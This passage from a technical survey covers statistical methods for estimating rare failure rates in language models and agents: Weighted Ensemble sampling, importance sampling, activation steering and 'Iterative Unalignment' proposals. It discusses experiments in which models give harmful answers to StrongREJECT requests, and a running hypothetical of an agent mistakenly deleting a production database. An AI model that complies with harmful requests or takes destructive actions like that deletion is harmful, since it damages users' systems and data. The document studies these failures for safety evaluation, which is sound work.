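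Some failures, like the wildcard deletion in the last section, have no early signs for a score to track. $V$ stays flat until the command, so the evidence comes mainly from the starting rollouts, and a thousand clean ones rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. The model writes its command one token at a time, so an evaluator who controls the sampling could fork a run partway through the command. If a single token determines whether the failure happens, it may be better to record that token's probability at the same point in every ordinary rollout and average the results.

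### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Huber and Kim introduced Weighted Ensemble sampling in 1996 to simulate how proteins come together, and it is now common in molecular simulation. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. It resembles splitting but keeps the number of runs fixed:

1. Start $N$ responses, called walkers, each with a weight of $1/N$.
2. Extend every walker by a set number of tokens, sampling from the target model. The weights stay the same.
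3. Sort the walkers into bins, using a score or clusters.
4. Divide the $N$ places in the next round equally among the bins that contain at least one walker.
5. Fill the places in each bin by drawing from its walkers, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Give each copy an equal share of the bin's total weight.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that failed.

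Suppose eight walkers each have a weight of 1/8, with seven in a common bin and one in a rare bin. Each bin gets four places. The walker in the rare bin splits into four copies, each with a weight of 1/32. In the common bin, four walkers drawn from the seven replace them, each with a weight of 7/32. The total weight is still 1, but half the computation now goes to the rare bin.

The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as in splitting. If a bin has total weight $W$ and $n$ places, a walker of weight $w$ receives $nw/W$ copies on average, each with weight $W/n$, so the expected total weight of its copies is $w$. This holds for any choice of bins, including clusters fitted to the walkers themselves, as long as the choice doesn't depend on anything that happens later.

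The bins do affect the variance. Suppose there are $K$ rounds. Let $q_{k,b}$ be the probability that an ordinary response is in bin $b$ after $k$ rounds, and $a_{k,b}$ the share of walkers that the method places there. Liu and colleagues prove that as $N$ grows,

$$N\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \;\to\; \sum_{k,\,b} \frac{q_{k,b}^2}{a_{k,b}}\,U_{k,b} \;+\; \sum_{k \ge 1,\,b} \frac{q_{k,b}^2}{a_{k,b}}\,S_{k,b}.$$

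The left-hand sum runs from round $k = 0$ to $K-1$ and comes from randomness in how each walker continues. $U_{k,b}$ measures how much a response's failure probability typically varies with the text the model adds in the next round. The right-hand sum comes from randomness in which walkers the method copies. $S_{k,b}$ is the variance of the failure probability among the responses in a bin, so it is zero if they all have the same failure probability.

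For naive Monte Carlo, $N$ times the variance is $p(1-p)$. Weighted Ensemble is more efficient only if its two sums add up to less than that. Liu and colleagues call the ratio of $p(1-p)$ to this total the gain, and it gives the number of ordinary samples equivalent to one walker.

The formula also shows how the method can do worse than naive sampling. With 12 bins and equal allocation, a bin that contains 99% of ordinary responses gets only a twelfth of the walkers. If the score puts a dangerous response in that bin, the response has roughly a twelfth of its usual chance of surviving to the next round. Extra bins help only if they separate dangerous responses from harmless ones. Under equal allocation, doubling the number of bins lowers the variance only if it cuts the sum of $q_{k,b}^2(U_{k,b}+S_{k,b})$ by more than half.

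The proof of the formula assumes that the evaluator fixes the bins in advance. Liu and colleagues fitted their clusters to samples, so they treat the formula as an approximation.

### Tests on toxic stories

The stories came from TinyStories-33M, a four-layer model trained on simple stories for children. It continued each of four openings for 20 tokens. A test used 14,336 walkers, which the method resampled every four tokens. To form the bins, Liu and colleagues averaged the last layer's activations over the tokens generated so far and grouped the averages into 12 clusters. After the eighth token, they switched to bins based on the toxicity score because they reasoned that the classifier then had enough text to judge. They also tried binning by other activations, by the toxicity score alone, and at random.

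The comparison methods, Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, learn an altered way of sampling that makes failures common, then correct for the alteration. Both had the same budget of 14,336 samples and used 10,240 of them for training.

One opening describes a girl who finds a huge cabinet in the living room. Liu and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 1.24 in 100,000 from 1,048,576 ordinary samples and used that rate as the reference. The table gives estimates per 100,000 over a reported 40 repetitions.

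| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Tests that gave zero | Gain over naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters (last layer, all tokens), then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Clusters (layers 3 and 4, latest token), then toxicity score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Clusters (layer 3, latest token), then toxicity score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
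| Random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | not given |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | not given |

With the best score, each walker was worth about two ordinary samples. This was a modest improvement, and a single test still had a relative error of about 160%, compared with about 240% for naive Monte Carlo with 14,336 samples. The methods differed much more in how often they returned zero, which naive Monte Carlo would have done in about 84% of tests. With the toxicity score alone, the method was less efficient than naive sampling, and random bins were worse still. On all four openings, the selected cluster scores had gains above 1, while random bins had gains between 0.15 and 0.33.

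Differences in how close the averages are to the reference mean very little, because every average in the table, even the one for random bins, is compatible with it. Liu and colleagues emphasize this closeness, which is 1.0% for one cluster score and 4.2% for another, against 10.5% for Twisted SMC and 34.7% for LMTailRisk. But the reference rests on about 13 failures, which gives it a relative error of about 28%. For the best score, the standard error over 40 tests is about a quarter of the estimate, so agreement to within 4% is partly luck.

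The standard deviations are better evidence. For the two rival methods, the same formula gives a gain of about 0.5 for Twisted SMC and 0.6 for LMTailRisk, so on this opening neither reduced sampling enough to make up for its training. Counting only the 4,096 samples each method drew after training raises the gains to about 1.6 and 2.2. An evaluator who needed many more samples for the same failure might therefore do just as well with LMTailRisk.

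The standard deviation can also mislead. For the opening "Once upon a time, there was a", the reference rate was 2.19 in 100,000, based on about 23 failures. With the toxicity score alone, the average over 40 tests was only 0.27 in 100,000, which is 87.6% too low, and the standard deviation was 0.80. Because the gain depends on the spread and not on the average, this setting received a gain of 23.63, the highest of those compared for that opening. The estimator is unbiased, so most likely rare, very large estimates make up most of its expected value and none occurred in the 40 tests. An evaluator without a reference would have reported 0.27 with a standard error of 0.13, when the reference rate was about eight times higher.

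Results were just as unstable when other settings changed. On the same opening, the average error of the preferred cluster score was 10.0% with 12 bins and 91.2% with 16. Cutting the number of walkers by 16%, to 12,048, raised the error to 95.5%. Liu and colleagues say the extra bins left too few walkers in each bin. But the expected value is the same in all these settings, so an average that is off by 90% means that 40 repetitions were too few to estimate it accurately.

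The cluster scores in the table also benefited from selection. They are among the four combinations of activations and switching points, out of 32, that came closest to the reference on the cabinet opening. The worst of the 32 was off by 467.5%. Clusters from the last layer did fairly well on all four openings, which is some reason to try them first, but an evaluator facing a new failure would have no reference for choosing among the combinations.

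### Tests on harmful requests

Liu and colleagues also tested larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures whether a model gives useful help with harmful tasks. They gave each model one request from each of six categories. Responses were up to 256 tokens long, and the method resampled 1,024 walkers every 16 tokens, switching from clusters to the benchmark's grader after token 96. The table shows, for three of the Llama requests, how far the average of five tests was from a reference based on 10,000 samples.

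| Request | Reference rate | Twisted SMC | LMTailRisk | Weighted Ensemble, grader only | Weighted Ensemble, clusters then grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 54.4% | 30.9% | 31.7% | 13.9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 79.3% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 15.8% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 100% | 128.8% | 61.2% | 25.6% |

The version with clusters had the lowest error in all 12 combinations of model and category. It was also faster, taking 90 minutes on Llama compared with 109 for Twisted SMC and 176 for LMTailRisk.

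However, these failures are hardly rare, so the obvious comparison is with naive Monte Carlo at the same budget. For the disinformation request, 1,024 ordinary samples would contain about 27 failures and give a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for the cluster version. For hate and harassment, naive Monte Carlo would have given 0.60, compared with 0.76 for the cluster version. The cluster version was clearly better only for illegal goods, with 0.07 compared with 0.16 for naive Monte Carlo, and five tests are too few to measure its standard deviation well. The experiment therefore shows that Weighted Ensemble can beat two methods that were short of training data, but not that it beats naive Monte Carlo.

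### Changing the definition of failure

An evaluator may decide after a test that the definition of failure was too narrow. Weighted Ensemble samples only from the target model, so its finished responses and their weights remain valid under any new definition, and the evaluator can regrade them without generating more. The other methods concentrate their samples on the original failure and may miss the kinds of failure that the new definition adds.

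Liu and colleagues tested this with an opening about a rhinoceros, lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 after the samples had been drawn. The reference rate rose from 4.39 to 28.9 per 100,000. Estimates from the existing samples rose only to 11.3 for Twisted SMC and 12.1 for LMTailRisk, which are 60.9% and 58.1% below the reference. Weighted Ensemble gave 28.5 with last-layer clusters and 33.0 with the toxicity score alone. The reference rate at the lower threshold is based on about 300 failures, so the Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk shortfalls are far too large to be noise.

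This was an easy kind of change because a story that scores 4 is a milder case of one that scores 5, so bins that favor one will tend to favor the other. If the new definition had added an unrelated kind of failure, the estimate would still have been unbiased, but the bins might have thinned out the runs that led to that failure.

For an agent, reusing samples this way could save a lot of computation. An evaluator who had counted only deletions of the production database could later include deletions of its backups, if they had saved the final state of each environment as well as the transcript. Running the method on an agent would be harder than regrading its results, because the walkers in these experiments were short texts that took almost no computation to copy at each round of resampling.

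## The theory of importance sampling over an agent's actions

Splitting and Weighted Ensemble sampling draw every token from the target model and change only which runs continue. Importance sampling instead draws tokens from an altered model, called the proposal policy, and corrects for the change by giving each failure an importance weight.

### How the environment cancels

Let $h_t$ stand for everything that has happened in a rollout before the agent's action $a_t$, and $o_t$ for the environment's response, including changes the model never sees. The target model takes the action with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, and the environment responds with probability $E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$. The proposal policy takes the same action with probability $q(a_t \mid h_t)$. The importance weight of a rollout with $T$ actions is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under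 the proposal policy:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{q(a_t \mid h_t)\,E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{q(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The environment's terms cancel in the importance weight because they are the same under the target and proposal policies. An action is a string of tokens, so the weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token the model wrote. Tool output affects these ratios because it is in the model's context, but it adds no ratios to the product.

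After $N$ rollouts under the proposal policy, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\,\Phi(\tau_i).$$

It is unbiased because each rollout's probability under the proposal policy, times its weight, is its probability under the target model.

Suppose a proposal policy makes each of the database agent's three mistakes half the time. The target model lists the production database in 1 rollout in 100, so that step has a ratio of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The ratios for writing the script and running it are 0.1 and 0.04. One proposal rollout in eight ends in a deletion, and each deletion has a weight of 0.00008, the product of the three ratios. The target model's deletion rate is therefore 0.00008/8, or 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 proposal rollouts would contain about 125 deletions and estimate this rate with a relative error of about 8%. Naive Monte Carlo would need about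 14 million rollouts to match that error.

The cancellation comes from off-policy evaluation, a branch of reinforcement learning that uses data from one decision policy to evaluate another. It is useful because the environment's probabilities are typically unavailable, as *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) notes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) writes out a version for conversations, where a simulated user takes the environment's place and adds no term to the weight. The paper leaves this version to future work, and its experiments use single responses.

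### When the cancellation holds

The environment has to respond to the same action in the same way, whichever model took it. A steered model that runs more slowly can break this condition by triggering timeouts that the target model would avoid. If the agent delegates work to a second copy of itself and the evaluator steers that copy too, the weight must include the copy's tokens. If the evaluator makes server errors more frequent to provoke failures, the weight must also account for the change in their probabilities.

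Both models' token probabilities must be exact and include the effects of temperature and any other sampling settings, because small errors compound over a run. If rounding shifts every token's log ratio by 0.001 in the same direction, the weight of a 2,000-token run is off by a factor of about 7.

The proposal policy must also be able to produce every failing run that the target model can produce. Yang and colleagues require only this, which is enough because runs that don't fail contribute zero to the estimate. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to cover all of the target's outputs.

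Truncated sampling can break this last condition. Many systems discard all but the most likely tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities. If the deployed agent works this way, the weight must use its truncated probabilities, which are zero for discarded tokens. Otherwise, the estimate includes failures the agent cannot produce. Truncating the proposal policy is more dangerous. If half of the target's failures, weighted by probability, contain tokens that the proposal policy discards, the estimate converges to half the true rate. Sampling from the proposal policy without truncation is safer.

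Importance sampling may be impossible through a closed interface. The evaluator needs the target model's probability for every token in a transcript that a different model wrote, and an interface that returns only text or hides the model's reasoning can't supply all of these probabilities. Angell and colleagues point out that the importance weight must include the reasoning tokens even if the judge reads only the final answer. Their steering also requires access to the model's parameters. Splitting requires neither token probabilities nor parameters, as long as the evaluator can save and continue runs.

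### Event scarcity and weight dispersion

Let $r$ be the proposal policy's own failure rate. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The left-hand term represents event scarcity and is the naive Monte Carlo formula with $r$ in place of $p$. The right-hand term represents weight dispersion. The chi-square divergence, $\chi^2$, equals the variance of the weights among the proposal policy's failing runs, divided by the square of the weights' mean. The divergence is zero if the proposal policy makes every failing run more likely by the same factor.

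Effective sample size expresses the dispersion as a number of runs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2},$$

where both sums cover the failing runs. If all the weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of failures observed, and if one weight dwarfs the others, it is close to 1. In the long run, the effective fraction of failing runs is $1/(1+\chi^2)$, a relation that *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) calls well known. The relative error is then about one over the square root of the effective number of failures. In the database test, a $\chi^2$ of 9 would make 125 deletions worth about 12, and the relative error would rise from 8% to 28%.

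Both terms are zero if the proposal policy draws only failing runs, each with probability $P(\tau)/p$, where $P(\tau)$ is the run's probability under the target model. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single rollout gives the exact answer. But constructing this ideal proposal requires knowing $p$. At each step, the ideal proposal would multiply the target's probability for a token by the ratio of $V$ after the token to $V$ before it, where $V$ is the ideal progress score from the last section. For example, it would list the production database with probability 0.01 × 0.001/0.00001 = 1.

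Even the best proposal policy may not reach zero variance, because the evaluator controls the agent's actions but not the environment. If a deletion also requires a server timeout that happens one time in 50, no proposal policy can produce the deletion in more than 2% of rollouts unless it can make timeouts more likely or try repeatedly.

### How weights collapse with length

Suppose that the log ratios on failing runs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, which means that the two models typically differ by about 10% on a token's probability. After $L$ tokens, the logarithm of the weight has variance $0.01L$ and is roughly normal. For a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, the effective fraction is

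$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}\,w)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,w^2} = e^{-s^2} = e^{-0.01L}.$$

| Tokens written by the model | Effective fraction of failing runs | Failing runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 270 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 2.2 million |
| 2,000 | 2 in a billion | 49 billion |

If the proposal policy fails in one rollout in eight and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, importance sampling has higher variance than naive Monte Carlo beyond about 940 tokens, and an agent can easily write 2,000. The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration. Real ratios may be almost exactly 1 on routine tokens and far from 1 at a few decisions, and positive correlation between them would make the variance grow faster.

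The variance makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it comes mostly from extremely rare, enormous weights. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the required number of samples is roughly $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between the target's distribution over failures and the proposal policy. In the 2,000-token example, this is about 22,000 failing runs instead of 49 billion. But this figure is accurate only to within the typical variation in the log weights, which is a factor of about 90 here. To cover all but about 2% of the target's failures, the evaluator would still need more than 100 million failing runs. With only 1,000, the estimate would typically be around a tenth of the true rate.

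Researchers in off-policy evaluation call this problem the curse of horizon. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove under mild assumptions that the variance of the plain estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, a common way to steady the estimate, doesn't remove the problem. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that with $H$ steps, the resulting estimator can need on the order of $2^H$ runs to cut its squared error by a constant factor.

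Some of that field's solutions replace the product with a ratio of how often each policy visits a given state. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that in some cases the variance then grows only with the square of the number of steps. This works when many different histories lead to the same state. A language-model agent acts on its whole transcript, which almost never repeats, so the ratio for a state is the same as the original product.

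An evaluator can at least stop multiplying likelihood ratios once the failure has happened. The later ratios average to 1 under the proposal policy, so including them only adds noise. In the running example, the last ratio needed is the one for the delete command.

### Under-coverage

Weight collapse is usually visible because a few runs dominate the sum. Under-coverage, in which the proposal policy undersamples some of the ways the target model fails, may not be detectable from the weights.

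In the version of the database agent with two routes to failure, the bad script causes 1 deletion per 100,000 rollouts, and the unnoticed switch to the production account causes 2. Suppose the evaluator steers the agent toward bad scripts so strongly that they cause a deletion in half of all rollouts. The steered agent rarely gets as far as switching accounts, and deletes the database that way only once in a million rollouts.

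A test of 1,000 rollouts would then contain about 500 deletions, each with a weight of 0.00002. Because these weights are equal, the effective sample size would be 500 out of 500. The evaluator would report a rate of 1 in 100,000, give or take 3%, when the true rate is three times that. The test would usually miss the deletions that account for the difference, which have a weight of 20. With them included, the true effective sample size is only about 1/220,000 of the number of deletions sampled. About one test in a thousand would include such a run, and its estimate would be nearly 700 times the true rate.

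Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give the exact condition for avoiding this. Relative to the true rate, a failing run contributes $w/(Np)$ to the estimate. As failures become rarer and $N$ grows, the relative error goes to zero if and only if this ratio goes to zero for nearly all failing runs drawn from the target model. For the account switch, the ratio is about 670 at $N$ = 1,000, and account-switch runs make up two-thirds of the target's failures. Beh and colleagues also prove that seeing many failures under the proposal policy is necessary but not sufficient for the relative error to go to zero.

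The condition concerns the target policy's failures, but the evaluator has only failures sampled from the proposal policy. Yang and colleagues therefore use effective sample size as rough feedback for training a proposal policy, not as a certificate, since $\chi^2$ can be arbitrarily large while the observed weights look even. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result about the estimated variance. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably look small enough, however far the estimate is from converging. That sample size can be astronomically large, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. They prefer to check the largest single weight's share of the total, but they also construct a case where this check fails. The proposal draws evenly from a long list, while the target puts just over half its probability on one item and spreads the rest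 evenly. Until that item is drawn, every weight is exactly one half, so the check does not detect the problem.

Evidence from outside the sample is more useful. If the evaluator has a transcript of a real failure, from an incident or a splitting test, they can score it under both models without running the agent again. A weight above 1 means that the failure is less likely under the proposal policy than under the target model. This check would expose the account switch, but only if someone had already found an example of it.

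### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to control the weights is to steer less. Angell and colleagues sample the first tokens of a response from an unsafe model and the rest from the target model, so the later tokens all have a ratio of exactly 1. In the database example, the evaluator could limit steering to the steps where the agent writes the list of duplicates and the script. The length of the run would then have little effect on the weights, but the proposal policy would fail less often. The agent, unsteered after those steps, would still catch its mistake 49 times in 50, so 1,000 rollouts would contain about five deletions instead of 125. The evaluator must also know which decisions to steer. Failures that begin at other decisions keep moderate weights, but they are about as rare as they are without steering.

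Another remedy is to resample during the run, copying unfinished runs with large weights and dropping those with small ones, much as splitting does. Resampling in proportion to weight alone undoes the steering. In the database example, half the runs have listed the production database after the first decision, each with a weight of 0.02, while the others each have a weight of 1.98. Resampling then leaves only 1% of runs in the dangerous state, which is the target model's own rate. To keep the dangerous runs, the evaluator has to multiply each weight by an estimate of $V$, so the method still needs a good progress score. It also needs snapshots, and its copies share ancestors.

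Capping the ratio at each token limits how much any one decision can affect a rollout's weight. Angell and colleagues do this by mixing the two models. If a share $\alpha$ of each token's probability comes from the target model, no token's ratio can exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 the cap is 2 per token, but the cap on a 2,000-token run is $2^{2000}$, which is too large to be useful. Mixing whole rollouts is safer. The evaluator runs the unaltered target model in half the rollouts and the steered model in the rest, and computes every weight against the average of the two models' probabilities for the entire run. No weight can then exceed 2, whatever the run's length, and the variance is at most about twice that of naive Monte Carlo. However, half the budget goes to unsteered rollouts, and the account switch would still be absent from about 99% of tests with 1,000 rollouts.

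A cap in the opposite direction stops the proposal policy from making any token more than, say, twice as likely as the target model does. This prevents the policy from concentrating probability on one phrase, but it doesn't stop other tokens from becoming too rare. It also means that the policy can raise the probability of a failure that depends on a single token only from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Capping large weights after sampling is easier still and makes the estimates steadier, but it biases them downward because the runs it discounts are the failures that the proposal policy most undersamples.

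## Experiments with models steered toward failure

Several research groups have tried importance sampling and related methods on language models. In every experiment in this section, a model wrote a single response to a fixed prompt, without using tools. The results show how well researchers can build a proposal policy for text, which is easier than building one for an agent's whole run.

### Activation steering

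Angell and colleagues created their proposal distributions with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it generates text. The vector makes harmful answers more likely, and scaling it up increases their probability further.

An initial experiment tested how often models that look safe fail under repeated sampling. Five models responded to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, with no attempt to trick them into complying. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its top-ranked token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it responded to each request 10,000 times with ordinary sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

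The proposal has three settings: the strength of the steering, the number of opening tokens before the target model takes over, and the share of the target's probabilities in the mixture. To choose them, Angell and colleagues drew $k$ trial responses $y_i$ under randomly chosen settings and gave each its importance weight $w$. They then picked the settings $\phi$ that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,\Phi(y_i)\,\log q_\phi(y_i).$$

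The weights favor settings that make the target's own failures likely, so a proposal isn't chosen just because it fails often. A kind of failure that never appears in the trial responses doesn't affect the choice. Angell and colleagues ran this search on 10% of the requests and used one proposal per model for all the requests.

With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to reference values based on 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000.

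The references are too small to support that last figure. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference of 10,000 samples contains one failure on average, and none at all 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out the requests whose reference was zero, so at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 the remaining references average 1.6 in 10,000. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, about one reference in ten remains, and it is at least ten times too high. The agreement is good evidence at rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, where a reference usually contains ten or more failures.

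They also raised every estimate below one in a million to one in a million. This floor probably affects the size of the reported gain, because their error measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the reference. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, naive Monte Carlo with 1,000 samples returns zero about 90% of the time, and the floor makes each zero count as an error of a factor of 100. A floor of 1 in 100,000 would have made that error a factor of 10.

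Two more tests measured sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated failure rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody can check the lower number, which may be that small only because the steered model missed the ways Phi-4 usually fails. The higher estimates are more believable because ordinary sampling produced harmful answers sooner on the rewordings with the highest estimates.

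Because of this sensitivity, the failure rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another, which matters when estimating an average over tasks. Angell and colleagues used the estimates from 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the chance that the worst request among the others would exceed a given failure rate. But they seem to have split the rewordings at random, so most of the held-out requests would have been new wordings of requests already in the first group.

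### Training a copy of the model

Yang and colleagues train the proposal instead of steering it. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, starts from a copy of the target model and adjusts a small set of added weights. At each of 300 steps, the copy writes 128 responses, and the training algorithm changes the weights to increase the average of

$$S(y) - \lambda R(y).$$

$S$ is the surrogate, a score that pushes the copy toward the failure. $R$ is the regularizer, a penalty for moving away from the target model, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

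The surrogate guides training while $\Phi$ is still zero on nearly every response, and it doesn't have to define the failure. Most of the experiments asked whether a particular token $v$ appears anywhere in a response of $L$ tokens, and there the surrogate was the average log probability that the copy $q$ gives to that token:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log q(v \mid y_{<\ell}),$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before position $\ell$. This number is informative even if the token never appears.

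For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate that rewards the delete command alone. This surrogate would also favor runs in which the agent lacks the permissions, but those runs only waste samples. Scoring some real failures too low is much worse, because it causes under-coverage that the penalty can't undo.

The penalty compares the copy with the target model $\pi$ over every possible next token $u$, at every position:

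$$R(y) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{u} q(u \mid y_{<\ell}) \log \frac{q(u \mid y_{<\ell})}{\pi(u \mid y_{<\ell})}.$$

$R$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, taken in the direction that penalizes the copy for concentrating on a few phrases. Its largest terms come from responses to which the copy assigns too much probability, so they tend to appear in the copy's samples. The chi-square divergence in the variance formula seems a more natural penalty, but its largest terms come from failures that the copy rarely produces, and a batch of 128 responses usually misses them.

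With a fixed $\lambda$, training could go wrong in two ways. If the penalty was too weak, the copy settled on a few ways to fail and the estimates came out far too low. If it was too strong, the copy hardly ever failed. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ after every step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda \exp\left[0.01\,(\rho - e)\right],$$

where $e$ is the effective sample size divided by the number of responses and $\rho$ is a target value for it. Uneven weights make $e$ small and so strengthen the penalty. Until 10% of responses fail, $e$ covers the whole batch, and after that only the failures.

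### Results on token events

The experiments covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, with responses of 10 to 50 tokens. For single-token events, Yang and colleagues could calculate accurate reference rates by adding up, along ordinary responses, the probability that the token appears for the first time at each position:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \pi(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[v \notin y_{<\ell}].$$

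Every response contributes to this sum, whether or not the token appears in it. Even for the rarest events, the references had relative errors of about 1%, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples. (Anyone who actually wanted the rate of a single token would use this formula and skip importance sampling.)

For 50-token responses from GPT-2 and events with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, naive Monte Carlo needed about 92 million responses to put 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 after training, a gain of about 84,000-fold. Counting training reduces the gain to 949-fold. Across the 80 groups of settings with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the median gain was 5,670-fold.

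Gains were much smaller when a failure required three particular words, as in these examples with ten-token responses from GPT-2:

| Event | True rate | Naive responses needed | Responses needed after training | Gain with training counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| Three words in order | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| Three words in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
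| Three words in any order | 1 in 12,000 | 37,162 | 640 | 0.56 |
| Three words in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

Dividing the naive budgets by the gains shows that training takes about as much compute as 67,000 ordinary responses, whatever the failure rate. Naive Monte Carlo meets the same accuracy standard with about $3/p$ responses, because a 95% chance of sampling at least one failure is enough. For these events, training therefore saves compute only when failures are rarer than about 1 in 22,000. At the database agent's rate of 1 in 100,000, the gain would be about four. The gains in the hundreds and thousands arise mostly because the naive budget grows with $1/p$ while the compute for training hardly changes.

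### What the token results imply for long runs

Yang and colleagues found that the number of responses needed after training did not rise steadily with response length. It was 349 at 10 tokens, 255 at 30 and about 1,100 at 50. They suggest that the method could remain useful over longer runs, and believe that using a language model as the proposal may make risks tractable to estimate for agents that work alone for a long time.

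Long responses, however, cause unusually little difficulty when the event is a single token. A proposal could give the target token a probability of 1.4% at each of 50 positions, so that the token would appear in about half of all responses. Every other token would become only 1.4% less likely, which would change the weight of a whole response by at most a factor of two. The same is true of a 2,000-token response if the probability at each position is 0.035%. Failures that require several related decisions don't have this property, and the three-word results are a better guide to them.

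The paper cautions that larger models and more complex events may make the weights harder to control. Gemma 2 needed about four times as many responses as GPT-2 on comparable ten-token events. The paper also notes that realistic failures lack reference rates precise enough to test an estimator.

With an agent, a surrogate that rewards the command to delete the production database would also encourage the copy to issue it at the first opportunity. The target agent almost never does this. It deletes the database after a series of mistakes that each look reasonable. A copy that skips those mistakes would fail often, but its failures would provide little information about the target's. The penalty discourages this, but no experiment has tested whether it is enough. Training would also be slow, because the copy would have to act in a real environment. If each run took ten minutes, replacing the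 38,400 responses used to train one proposal with agent runs would require about 270 days of agent time.

### Learning what a partial response will become

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, or Twisted SMC, combines importance sampling with copying unfinished responses. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues introduced it to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), as a general way to sample text that scores highly on some function of the finished response. They used it to generate undesirable outputs, write reviews with a chosen sentiment and fill in missing text.

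A learned "twist function" estimates the expected final score of each partial response, and these estimates guide the copying. If the score is the failure rule $\Phi$, the perfect twist function is $V$, the ideal progress score. The twist function also steers the choice of tokens to approximate the ideal proposal.

Yang and colleagues point out that the usual way of training a twist function requires failing responses, so they left Twisted SMC and activation steering out of their comparisons. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* describes the same difficulty when the target text is unlikely under the base model, and reduces it by repeatedly retraining the base model toward that text. An evaluator could use the retrained model as a proposal but would still have to compute the weights against the original model.

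*Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models* (2026), by the group that ran the Weighted Ensemble experiments, takes the remedy from multilevel splitting. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a curriculum built on a classifier's score. The twist function first learns from responses with moderately high scores, which are easier to find, and then from responses with progressively higher scores.

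The curriculum requires a score that rises gradually toward failure. A toxicity classifier supplies one, but a database is either deleted or not, so the evaluator would have to design milestones. Xun and colleagues similarly argue that most real failures have no intermediate signal, and that designing one for each behavior makes a test less representative of practice. They therefore excluded the method from their benchmark, which gives each method only a yes or no for every response.

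### Extrapolating between two models

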